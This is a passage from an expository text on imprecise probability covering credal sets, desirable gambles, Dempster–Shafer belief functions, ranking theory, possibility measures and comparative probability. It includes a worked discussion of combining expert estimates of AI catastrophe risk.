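The calculation is a linear programme. It finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns must satisfy constraints that are also weighted sums. To price the ticket for Ana, let w, d and l be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. None of them can be negative, and they must satisfy w + d + l = 1 and w ≥ d ≥ l. The price is the minimum of w + 2d, which is 1. Any further judgement adds a constraint. For example, someone who would pay 0.21 for a gamble rules out every probability function that gives it an expected value below 0.21. If no function satisfies all the constraints, her judgements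 expose her to a sure loss. In the horse race, natural extension raises the price for A from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the other prices unchanged.

The answer for the ticket can also be derived without assigning probabilities. At a price of 1, the ticket gains nothing if Spain wins, gains 1 on a draw and loses 1 on a loss. This is an even-stakes bet on a draw against a loss, which Ana accepts because she thinks a draw is at least as probable as a loss. In general, the lowest expected value of a gamble equals the highest price at which buying it does at least as well, whatever happens, as some combination of bets the person already accepts.

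Verbal judgements can also supply constraints. Antonucci reproduces a scale, which he credits to Walley, where "very probable" means a probability of at least 0.75 and "has a good chance" means one between 0.4 and 0.85. Computing with the resulting set of probabilities is often difficult because its number of extreme points can grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

### Desirable gambles

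A gamble is desirable to a person if she strictly prefers having it to having nothing. De Cooman and Miranda, following Walley's later work, describe a state of belief by the set of all gambles the person finds desirable, and they call the set coherent if it satisfies three axioms:

- The gamble that always pays zero is not desirable.
- A gamble that can never lose and might gain is desirable.
- If two gambles are desirable, so is any combination of them in positive amounts.

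It follows that no gamble is desirable if it can never gain. The smallest coherent set contains only the gambles that cannot lose and might gain, and it represents complete ignorance. A person's set of desirable gambles determines both her prices and her preferences. Her lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price such that the gamble minus any lower price is desirable to her. She prefers one gamble to another if the first minus the second is desirable.

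Suppose that Ana strictly prefers each of two bets to not betting. The first gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw, and the second gains 1 on a draw and loses 1 on a loss. The axioms then determine which gambles she must find desirable. These gambles are the ones whose payoffs are not all zero and whose running total, taken in the order win, draw, loss, never falls below zero. For example, payoffs of 2, −1 and −1 give running totals of 2, 1 and 0, so Ana must find that gamble desirable.

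Carla would pay the same prices as Ana for every gamble, so they have the same lower previsions. Carla does not want either of Ana's two bets as it stands, but she would take them if someone added a penny. She finds a gamble desirable only if it cannot lose and might gain, or if all its running totals are above zero. She and Ana differ only over gambles whose lower prevision is exactly zero.

This difference matters once they learn that Spain did not win. Their beliefs now depend on which gambles they want among those that pay nothing if Spain wins, which amount to bets that are called off in that case. Ana wants the bet on a draw against a loss, so she still thinks a draw at least as probable as a loss, and her interval for a draw runs from 1/2 to 1. Carla's test requires a running total above zero from the first payoff on, and a called-off bet starts with a zero. She therefore wants only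 those called-off bets that cannot lose and might gain, so her interval for a draw is vacuous, running from 0 to 1. Their prices were identical before the news, so no one could have predicted this difference from those prices.

The cause is the function (1, 0, 0), which gives "Spain did not win" a probability of zero, so conditioning it on that news would mean dividing by zero. This is rarely a problem with a single probability function and a finite number of states. It is much more common with credal sets, because one member that gives the event zero probability is enough, and anyone who keeps extreme functions in the set out of caution will have such members.

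De Cooman and Miranda take an example from Serafín Moral in which two unknown quantities, X and Y, can each be a or b, and every probability function in the credal set gives X = a probability zero. Two people have the same prices but different sets of desirable gambles. The first person's set contains only the gambles her prices require. The second person's set also contains every gamble that pays nothing if X is b and whose two payoffs for X = a add up to more than zero. If they learn that X is a, the first has no opinion about Y, while the second gives each value of Y a probability of exactly 1/2. A precise Bayesian can get a similar result by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. De Cooman and Miranda argue that sets of desirable gambles are more general than this approach and easier to work with.

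Suppose we divide the states into cells, and for each cell a person accepts the version of a gamble that is called off outside that cell. With finitely many cells, she must also accept the gamble itself, because it is the sum of the called-off versions. For infinitely many cells, Walley proposed an additional axiom that requires her to accept it, which *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP* (de Cooman, 2010) lists as full conglomerability. Williams did not require this axiom, and *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) imposes it only for the divisions on which a person intends to condition.

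### Accepting without desiring

A set of desirable gambles does not directly represent gambles that a person would accept without preferring them to no gamble. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos, 2025) therefore uses two sets, the gambles a person accepts and the subset she desires. She desires a gamble if she accepts it and rejects its opposite, and she is indifferent to it if she accepts both. She may also leave a gamble unresolved. The axiom linking the two sets is that the sum of an acceptable gamble and a desirable one is desirable.

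This allows finer distinctions about the match. Someone who thinks a draw at least as probable as a loss accepts the bet on a draw against a loss. If she thinks a draw more probable, she desires the bet, and if she thinks the two equally probable, she accepts both the bet and its reverse. Coussement and colleagues also describe learning in these terms. A person who learns that an event has occurred becomes indifferent between any two gambles that pay the same whenever it occurs. Their axioms are abstract enough to cover measurements on quantum systems as well as ordinary gambles.

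### Several kinds of independence

For a single probability function, X and Y are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities or, equivalently, if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. For credal sets these definitions are not equivalent, and *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (De Campos and Moral, 2013) compares five versions of independence.

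Even if the product rule holds for every extreme point of a credal set, learning about one event can reveal whether another occurred. Suppose someone knows that two lamps are wired to the same switch, so that seeing one would tell her the state of the other, but has no idea whether they are on or off. Her credal set has two extreme points, one where both lamps are certainly on and one where both are certainly off. Both satisfy the product rule, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0.

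Alternatively, we can require that learning about Y leaves the set of probabilities for X unchanged. Walley calls this epistemic irrelevance, and it can hold in one direction only. In one of De Campos and Moral's examples, the probability of X lies between 0.5 and 0.8 both before and after one learns whether Y is true. But the probability of Y, which is exactly 0.3 at first, lies between about 0.21 and 0.3 if X turns out to be true, and between 0.3 and about 0.52 if X is false. Epistemic independence is irrelevance in both directions.

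A more demanding definition, called strong independence, builds the joint set by multiplying every function for X with every function for Y and then adding all the averages of these products. This excludes the lamps, because the joint set would have to include the case where one is on and the other off. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) notes that strong independence implies epistemic independence but does not follow from it. A weaker assumption leaves more functions in the joint set, so the bounds on the quantity of interest can be wider.

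### The dispute over convexity

If independence required every function in the set to satisfy the product rule, convex sets could rarely meet the requirement, because averaging two functions can destroy an independence that holds under both, as the example of the two machines showed. Suppose X and Y are independent under both functions, and each has a probability of 1/3 under one function and 2/3 under the other. An equal mixture gives "both X and Y" a probability of 5/18, but independence would require 1/4.

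In general, if the two functions give X the probabilities a and c, and give Y the probabilities b and d, then mixing them with weights t and 1 − t makes the probability of both X and Y exceed the product of their probabilities by t(1 − t)(a − c)(b − d). This is zero only if the functions give X the same probability or give Y the same probability. De Campos and Moral prove that if every member of a convex set makes X and Y independent, then all its members give X the same probability or all give Y the same probability. So a person who has imprecise credences about both and wants to treat them as independent has to give up convexity or require independence only at the set's extreme points.

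One defence of requiring credal sets to be convex is that it makes no difference to prices. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) treats two credal sets as equivalent if they have the same convex hull, on the ground that beliefs affect decisions through lower and upper expected values. A set of desirable gambles does not distinguish them either, because, as *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) observes, it depends entirely on preferences between pairs of gambles.

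But a person can have opinions about groups of gambles that do not reduce to opinions about pairs. Suppose someone is sure that the probability of X is either 1/3 or 2/3, and has no view about which. She can buy a bet on X and a bet against X, each at a price of 0.6 and each returning 1. The bet on X is favourable if the probability is 2/3, and the bet against X is favourable if it is 1/3, so she can be sure that one of them is favourable without knowing which. If we made her set of probabilities convex, it would include 1/2, at which both bets are unfavourable, and she could no longer be sure of this. In 2018, Jasper De Bock and de Cooman developed a theory that takes such judgements as basic. It replaces the set of desirable gambles with a collection of sets, each of which contains at least one desirable gamble. *Results about sets of desirable gamble sets* (2024) extends its axioms to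 infinite sets of gambles.

These cases weaken the argument that assuming convexity is harmless. They do not affect Levi's reason for convexity, which is that averages of the probabilities in the set are possible compromises. But someone who is sure that X and Y are independent has a reason to reject the averages, because she knows they are wrong on that point.

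## Dempster–Shafer theory: belief, plausibility and the combination of evidence

Credal sets can represent almost any state of belief, but Miranda notes that they can be hard to elicit from a person. The theory of evidence that Dempster began and Shafer developed is less demanding. A person states how strongly her evidence supports various sets of possibilities, without having to divide the support for a set among its members. The theory's rule for combining bodies of evidence has both users and critics.

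### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of states and gives none to the empty set. The mass on a set is the support for the claim that the actual state is in that set, and for nothing more specific. The belief in a proposition is the total mass of the sets whose states all make it true. Its plausibility is the total mass of the sets with at least one state that makes it true. If no state in a set makes the proposition true, they all make its negation true, so the plausibility of a proposition is 1 minus the belief in its negation.

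Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates belief and plausibility with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Each face has a 1/6 chance of coming up, so she puts a mass of 1/6 on {star}, 2/6 on {blank} and 3/6 on {star, blank}. Her belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces might have stars. Her beliefs in a star and in a blank add up to only 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 measures her ignorance. If she had seen every face, belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

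With testimony, the masses come from the reliability of the source. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) gives the example of a witness who is 70% reliable and testifies that a killer is male. If the witness is unreliable, the testimony gives no information about the killer's sex, so 0.7 goes on {male} and 0.3 on {male, female}. The belief that the killer is male is then 0.7, and the belief that the killer is female is 0. A Bayesian who first thought the sexes equally likely would add half of the remaining 0.3 and arrive at 0.85 for male. Smets leaves that half out because the killer was not chosen at random from a population that is half male.

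Belief in this sense is the probability that the evidence guarantees a claim, which can be lower than the probability that the claim is true. Bjorndahl (2025), in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, gives the example of a friend who looks at a tossed coin and reports "heads". You think there is a 60% chance that the friend reports accurately, a 20% chance that he always says "heads", and a 20% chance that he always says "tails". After the report, the probability of heads is 4/5. The belief in heads is only 3/5, because it excludes the 1/5 probability that the coin landed heads but the friend would have said "heads" anyway.

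Belief functions cannot express everything that credal sets can. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) gives the example of three events, exactly one of which will happen, where all we know is that none has a probability above 1/2. Any two of them then have a combined probability of at least 1/2, while each alone might have a probability of 0. To match these lower bounds, a mass function would have to put 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 3/2, but masses must sum to 1.

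### Dempster's rule

In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, while Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. Only one person committed the murder. If one witness's reliability has no bearing on the other's, we can multiply the chances for each of the four combinations of reliable and unreliable witnesses.

| Mrs Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Chance | What the testimony establishes | After dividing by 0.4 |
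|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | 0.60 | a contradiction | – |
| reliable | unreliable | 0.20 | Mustard did it | 0.500 |
| unreliable | reliable | 0.15 | Plum did it | 0.375 |
| unreliable | unreliable | 0.05 | nothing | 0.125 |

The first case is impossible, since the witnesses cannot both be right. Its chance is the conflict, K = 0.6. Dempster's rule discards this case and divides the other chances by 1 − K = 0.4, so that they sum to 1 again. The belief that Mustard did it falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the plausibility that he did it is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

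In general, the rule takes every pair of sets, one from each mass function, and gives the product of their masses to the states that the two sets share. If they share none, the product goes into K:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Learning something for certain is a special case of combining evidence. In the witness example, 0.7 supports a male killer, and Phil and Tom are the only male suspects. If we learn that Phil is innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom. Smets named his version of the theory, the transferable belief model, after such transfers. Conditioning every member of a credal set can give different results.

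Other rules treat the conflict differently. Ronald Yager's rule counts K as ignorance instead of dividing by 1 − K. It would give Mustard a belief of 0.2 and Plum 0.15, and leave 0.65 on the set of all suspects.

### Two experts on an AI catastrophe

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote his brief about "p(doom)", the popular name for the probability that AI will cause an apocalypse. There is little evidence on the question, so he thinks the uncertainty is mostly ignorance, and that a single probability hides the extent of that ignorance. He proposes that experts give three numbers that sum to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will occur (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief in a catastrophe is then C, and its plausibility is C + I.

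In Lohn's illustrative example, one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. The combined result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean ignorance, the combined evidence establishes a catastrophe when either expert's evidence does, so the belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. The plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe.

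If the experts assign their remaining masses of 0.85 and 0.8 to no catastrophe, they agree on a catastrophe with a mass of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a mass of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule gives a catastrophe a belief of 0.03/0.71 = 0.042 and, because no ignorance remains, the same plausibility. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

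Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the remaining weight to ignorance, so the first expert's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7].

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
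| certainty against, 30% reliability | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| certainty against, 30% reliability | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Experts who say 15% and 20% together yield 4.2%, which may seem odd. Lohn attributes this to both independently providing evidence against a catastrophe. This is right if they started from even odds, in which case Bayes' theorem also gives 4.2%. But hardly anyone starts from even odds on a catastrophe. If both experts started at 1%, and independent evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, both found evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem gives about 81%. The triplets do not include the experts' starting probabilities, so an analyst who fills them in from stated probabilities can get the direction of the evidence wrong.

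### From belief back to probability

Lohn converts triplets to ordinary forecasts with the formula p = C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, it gives 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen. He points out that [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25, although the second expert has almost no evidence either way.

Smets used a different conversion, the pignistic probability (from the Latin *pignus*, a bet), which splits the mass of each set equally among its members. With two outcomes, it is C + I/2.

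| Triplet [C, N, I] | C/(C + N) | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 1 | 0.575 |

The last row is a serious problem for Lohn's formula, because an expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would have to call the catastrophe certain. Lohn adds in a footnote that ignorance amounts to a uniform prior of 0.5, but combining such a prior with the third triplet by Dempster's rule gives about 0.5, not 0.25. The plausibility transformation, which divides each outcome's plausibility by the sum of all the plausibilities, also gives about 0.5. Cobb and Shenoy argue that this transformation, rather than the pignistic one, is faithful to the meaning of belief functions.

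Smets argues for the even split with the example of a host who has to buy a drink in advance for one of two friends, chosen by a coin toss. He thinks she should get the same answer whether she converts her beliefs about each friend's taste into probabilities and then averages them, or averages the beliefs first and then converts. Only the pignistic rule satisfies both this requirement and two uncontroversial conditions. Lohn's formula violates the requirement. It converts [0.2, 0, 0.8] to 1 and [0, 0.8, 0.2] to 0, which average 0.5, but it converts the average triplet, [0.1, 0.4, 0.5], to 0.2.

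The choice of formula affects one of the brief's main suggestions. In a 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, a sceptical group put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups might have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. But under Smets's rule, the pignistic probabilities of these triplets are about 0.25 and 0.5. The rule also limits the ignorance of someone whose probability is 0.001 to at most 0.002. The two groups could still share a belief of 0.0005, but the sceptics would have to be almost certain that no catastrophe will occur.

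Lohn acknowledges other limits of the approach. It has several combination rules with "strange and varied outcomes", none of them always preferable, which he calls an important shortcoming. Belief and plausibility are as hard to elicit as probabilities, and analysts have had less practice with them. They might be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of her claims, as it can be with witnesses, but he hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to find out. His argument for the approach is that it makes communication clearer. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

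### Zadeh's two doctors

The conflict between the AI experts was mild. When sources conflict strongly, Dempster's rule can produce startling results. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) gives the best-known example. One doctor assigns 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, while another assigns 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The only diagnosis they share is the tumour, with a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Everything else is conflict, so K = 0.9999, and dividing by 1 − K gives the tumour a belief of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

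Defenders can reply that the fault is in the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no mass, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only the tumour is left, and multiplying their probabilities in the Bayesian way leads to the same conclusion. But doctors are fallible. If each has even a 1% chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015.

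This reply has merit, but it makes the answer depend heavily on a small allowance for error that the analyst has to remember to include. Yager's rule needs no such allowance, since it turns the 0.9999 into ignorance, but its result can depend on the order of combination. Suppose two experts are certain of a catastrophe and a third is certain there will be none. If we first combine two who disagree, the result is total ignorance, and adding the remaining expert makes a catastrophe certain. If we first combine the two who agree, adding the dissenter produces total ignorance.

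Smets skips the division and leaves the conflict on the empty set, where a large mass is a sign that something is wrong with the sources. But his pignistic formula, which gives the probabilities used for betting, divides by 1 minus that mass, so the doctors' patient would again have a tumour with probability 1.

Pearl thinks the division is reasonable if a contradiction is physically impossible, as when coded messages come from one consistent sender. But if the masses are the chances that various resources will be unavailable for a building project, a conflict means that no schedule meets all the constraints. That may well happen, so the planner should not discard it.

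### Evidence counted twice

Multiplying the masses is legitimate only if the sources are independent. Smets requires "distinct" pieces of evidence and admits that the concept is ill-defined. Suppose one colleague combines the reports of witnesses 1 and 2, and another combines those of witnesses 2 and 3. If their manager then combines the two results, she counts witness 2 twice. Dempster's rule does not correct for this double counting. For example, combining a belief of 0.2 with itself gives 0.36. If ten experts each have a belief of 0.2 in a catastrophe because they read the same article, the rule gives a combined belief of 0.89.

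Smets suggested that the manager look for the least committed belief function that could have come from both results, the one that assigns no more belief than it must. As of 2000, he had solved only special cases. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their masses and rescales it. In his example with 30% reliability, this gives a belief of 0.052, compared with 0.078 under Dempster's rule. Experts on AI risk have usually read many of the same arguments, so a pooled figure will often be safer, although the degree of overlap is hard to measure.

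### Why belief is not a bound on probability

With one body of evidence, we can safely read belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest possible values of an unknown probability, but Pearl argues that this reading stops making sense once we combine evidence. Lohn's two experts are an example. If the triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] were bounds, the probability of a catastrophe would have to be at least 0.15 and at least 0.2. A probability of 0.25 meets both conditions, but the combined belief of 0.32 would exclude it.

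Pearl therefore reads belief as the probability that the evidence proves a proposition, and doubts that this is what people need when they act. In his example, Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey. Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's belief that he will win is 0, because neither side of the coin guarantees a win. If he learns what kind of sandwich it is, his belief rises to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey, because one side of the coin now guarantees a win. Someone who acted on such beliefs would pay to learn the kind of sandwich, although the answer would not change his chance of winning.

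Smets agrees that belief is not a lower bound on a hidden probability, and he answers the worry about action by separating two levels. At the credal level a person holds beliefs, which need not follow the probability rules. At the pignistic level she converts those beliefs into a probability function in order to bet. On his view, betting arguments such as the one from sure loss show only that her bets must follow the probability rules. The separation solves the sandwich problem, because Paul's pignistic probability of winning is 1/2 both before and after he learns something.

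The drawback is that the pignistic (betting) probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Smets imagines a guard at a power plant who knows nothing about two circuits, one with two possible states and the other with three. The guard's pignistic probability is 1/2 for the first state of the first circuit and 1/3 for the first state of the second. He then reads in the manual that each of these states occurs exactly when the other does. Smets accepts that both probabilities stay the same, arguing that the guard's belief in each state is 0 and only the betting options differ. A critic can answer that the guard is now willing to bet at different odds on what he knows to be the same event.

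The separation also does not resolve every case of the kind Pearl raised. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3, and the first asks a jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent. Nobody knows how the jailer chooses if the first prisoner is guilty. Whichever name he gives, Dempster's rule raises the belief in the first prisoner's guilt to 1/2. All the belief is then assigned to individual prisoners, so the pignistic probability also rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The prisoner could have predicted this change in his betting odds before he asked.

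## Rankings, possibility measures and bare comparisons of likelihood

Someone who uses Dempster–Shafer theory still has to assign masses that add up to 1 and multiply them when she combines evidence. If she hesitates to state exact credences, she may also hesitate to state exact masses. Other theories need less arithmetic. In ranking theory, she grades how firmly she disbelieves things and calculates with the grades by taking minimums and subtracting. Possibility theory takes a maximum where probability theory adds. In comparative probability, she uses no numbers and only judges which of two events is more likely.

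### Grades of disbelief

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn published ranking theory in 1988 to provide a theory of plain belief, the attitude of taking something to be true. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn point out in *Ranking Theory* that beliefs, unlike degrees of belief, can be true or false, and they think theories of credence have trouble accounting for this.

A ranking function measures how firmly a person disbelieves each proposition by giving it a rank, which is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. A proposition has rank 0 if she does not disbelieve it, and a contradiction has rank infinity. The rank of "A or B" is the smaller of the ranks of A and B, since nobody can reject "A or B" more firmly than she rejects either one. She believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0. If the proposition and its negation both have rank 0, she suspends judgement.

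These rules guarantee that a person who believes two things also believes both together. Suppose Eva believes that her train will be on time and that the hotel has her booking. If "the train is late" has rank 3 and "the booking is lost" has rank 2, then "the train is late or the booking is lost" has rank 2, so she believes that neither is true. A probability threshold gives no such guarantee. Suppose belief means a probability of at least 0.9. If Eva gives each proposition 0.92 and thinks them independent, she believes each one but not their conjunction, which has a probability of about 0.85. In ranking theory the guarantee still holds if we count a proposition as believed only when its negation has a rank above 1, or above any other number.

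This has a drawback, as a fair lottery shows. Someone who knows that one of a thousand tickets will win gives "some ticket wins" rank 0, so she must give rank 0 to at least one ticket's winning. If she treats the tickets alike, she gives rank 0 to each ticket's winning, and she is not permitted to believe of any ticket that it will lose. Many people would say that they do believe this of each ticket. Some philosophers have therefore given up the requirement that beliefs be closed under conjunction, but Kern-Isberner and colleagues treat it as basic.

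### A change of mind about Tweetie

The rank of B given A is the rank of "A and B" minus the rank of A. Kern-Isberner and colleagues illustrate conditional ranks with an example in which someone knows only Tweetie's name. The table omits penguins that are not birds, whose ranks never fall below 8.

| Tweetie is | At first | After "it is a bird" | After "it is a penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bird that flies, not a penguin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
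| a bird that cannot fly, not a penguin | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| a penguin that flies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| a penguin that cannot fly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not a bird, flies | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| not a bird, cannot fly | 0 | 2 | 3 |

At first the person has no view on whether Tweetie is a bird or can fly, but she believes that it is not a penguin, because the lowest rank of any penguin case is 1. She also believes, conditional on Tweetie being a penguin, that it does not fly, because the rank of its flying is then 4 − 1 = 3.

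She then learns that Tweetie is a bird, and accepts this with firmness 2. The possibilities in which it is not a bird go up by 2, and the others stay where they are. She now believes that Tweetie is a bird that can fly. Next she learns, with firmness 1, that it is a penguin. The penguin possibilities go down by 1, so the best of them has rank 0, and the rest go up by 1. She now believes that Tweetie is a penguin that cannot fly. Both steps preserve the differences in rank among the possibilities that fit the evidence, and among those that do not, much as conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the states that fit the evidence. A Bayesian who had given "not a penguin" a probability of 1 could not have changed her mind this way, because conditioning on "penguin" would have meant dividing by zero.

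### Where the ranks come from

An ordering of beliefs from weakest to strongest shows which to give up first, but it doesn't provide a new ordering after beliefs change. Ranking theory uses numbers to provide one. Huber's handbook chapter *Ranking Theory* gives an example of the problem for the theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, which relies on such an ordering. Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and she thinks that weather forecasts are never wrong. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days and gives up her weakest belief, that Wednesday will be sunny. Tuesday turns out sunny, so either forecasts can be wrong or she misheard this one. The old ordering cannot settle which, because it doesn't include her new belief about the forecast. Ranks can, because revising them produces a complete new set of ranks. With Huber's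 numbers, Sophia concludes that forecasts are fallible and goes back to expecting sun on Wednesday.

To give the numbers a meaning, Huber proposes that the rank of a proposition is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the person stopped disbelieving it. He admits that real sources are seldom like this, since one expert can change our minds at once where a dozen others fail, and he regards the minimal source as a theoretical unit. Matthias Hild and Spohn found another way to measure ranks, from the way a person gives up beliefs one after another. Their method fixes ranks only up to a choice of unit, so two people who both give a proposition rank 4 need not disbelieve it equally firmly. According to Kern-Isberner and colleagues, experimenters have not used this method the way they have used betting odds. Ranks are easier to calculate with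 than probabilities, but it is doubtful that they are easier to elicit.

Huber also proved that an ideal reasoner's beliefs will stay consistent and closed under logical consequence, through any finite series of experiences, only if her grades of disbelief form a ranking function that she revises in the prescribed ways. This is a reason to adopt the theory for those who want their beliefs to be closed in this sense, but not for those who concluded from the lottery paradox that beliefs need not be closed.

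### Possibility and necessity

The economist G. L. S. Shackle had proposed something similar in 1949, when he described expectations by how surprised a person would be if an event happened. Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility theory in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it. The possibility of an event is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the event would be no surprise at all. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility of its negation.

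Suppose a parcel is due this week, and the evidence assigns a mass of 0.5 to Tuesday, 0.3 to the span from Monday to Wednesday, and 0.2 to the whole week. Each of these sets contains the one before it, and a belief function corresponds to a possibility measure exactly when the sets given mass are nested in this way. Tuesday has possibility 1, Monday and Wednesday have 0.5, and every other day has 0.2. The possibility of "Monday or Friday" is 0.5, the larger of the two days' possibilities, and this equals its plausibility. The necessity of arrival by Wednesday is 0.8, which is 1 minus the 0.2 possibility of a later arrival.

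Ranks and possibilities are easy to convert into each other. If we set a proposition's possibility to one half raised to the power of its rank, ranks of 0, 1 and 2 become possibilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The smallest rank becomes the largest possibility, and subtracting ranks becomes dividing possibilities. Kern-Isberner and colleagues therefore regard the two theories as formally equivalent, but they object that possibility theorists deliberately left the meaning of the numbers open, which makes it unclear how to define conditional possibility.

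They also deny that ranking theory is just a part of Dempster–Shafer theory, because beliefs change differently in the two. For example, suppose one witness supports "the killer is male" with a mass of 0.7 and another supports "the killer is female" with 0.6. Dempster's rule gives male a mass of about 0.48 and female about 0.31. The sets "male" and "female" are not nested, so the result is no longer a possibility measure, whereas revising a ranking function always yields another ranking function.

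### False confidence

Statisticians have recently found a use for possibility measures in inference about an unknown quantity when there is no prior information about it. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews this work. The usual Bayesian approach starts from a default prior, such as a flat one. Balch and colleagues proved in 2019 that this approach has a problem, as does any other method that turns data into a probability density for the unknown quantity. For any probability and any error rate below 1, there is a false hypothesis to which the method gives more than that probability, more often than that error rate.

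For example, suppose a laboratory measures the difference in weight between two samples, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 milligram. The weights are in fact equal, and the hypothesis is that they differ by more than 0.01 milligrams. If the reading is 0.5 milligrams, then with a flat prior the probability that the true difference lies within 0.01 milligrams of zero is about 0.007, so the false hypothesis gets a probability of about 0.993. It would get at least 0.99 whatever the reading, because the interval around zero is so narrow.

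A possibility measure avoids this when the possibility of each value is the chance, if that value were true, of a reading at least as far from it as the actual reading. The possibility of a difference within 0.01 of zero is then the largest possibility of any value in that interval, about 0.62, so the necessity of the false hypothesis is about 0.38. When a hypothesis of this kind is false, its necessity reaches 0.95 at most one time in twenty. Martin calls methods with this guarantee valid, and argues that they get it by giving up single probabilities rather than by lowering the standard of reliability.

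Critics reply that false confidence affects only trivial hypotheses, those that exclude almost nothing. Martin answers that it also affects many innocuous ones, and that a narrow hypothesis can be true. A Bayesian could respond that if exact equality is a serious possibility, the laboratory should give it some prior probability, which removes the problem in this example. But the laboratory would then have prior information, and Martin's argument is about cases without any. He concedes that complete ignorance is rare in practice, so the theorem counts mainly against default priors.

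### Likelier, with no numbers

Bruno de Finetti, who had based probability on prices, also tried to base it on comparisons alone. In 1949 he was answering the mathematician George Pólya, who thought that numbers should play little part in models of belief. He required judgements of the form "A is at least as likely as B" to satisfy four axioms:

- Of any two events, at least one is at least as likely as the other.
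- If A is at least as likely as B, and B as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
- An uncertain event is likelier than an impossible one and less likely than a certain one.
- If C overlaps neither A nor B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

De Finetti conjectured that whenever a person's comparisons of finitely many events satisfy these axioms, some probability function gives the same ordering. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959 with an ordering of the 32 events formed from five states. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, reproduces the four comparisons that together rule out any such function. Let each state be a win by one of five horses, a to e.

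Giving the horses weights of 10, 22, 2, 13 and 6 and ranking the events by total weight produces such an ordering. No two events have the same total, and the ordering agrees with a probability function.

| Judgement | Total weights |
|---|---|
| d is likelier than "a or c" | 13 against 12 |
| "a or e" is likelier than "c or d" | 16 against 15 |
| "b or c" is likelier than "a or d" | 24 against 23 |
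| "a, c or d" is likelier than "b or e" | 25 against 28 |

The weights support the first three judgements but not the last. No event has a total between 25 and 28, so the two events in the last row are neighbours in the ordering. If we swap them and leave everything else alone, the new ordering is still transitive, because the events were neighbours. It also still satisfies the fourth axiom, because the two events have no horse in common and together include every horse, so no horse can be added to both or removed from both.

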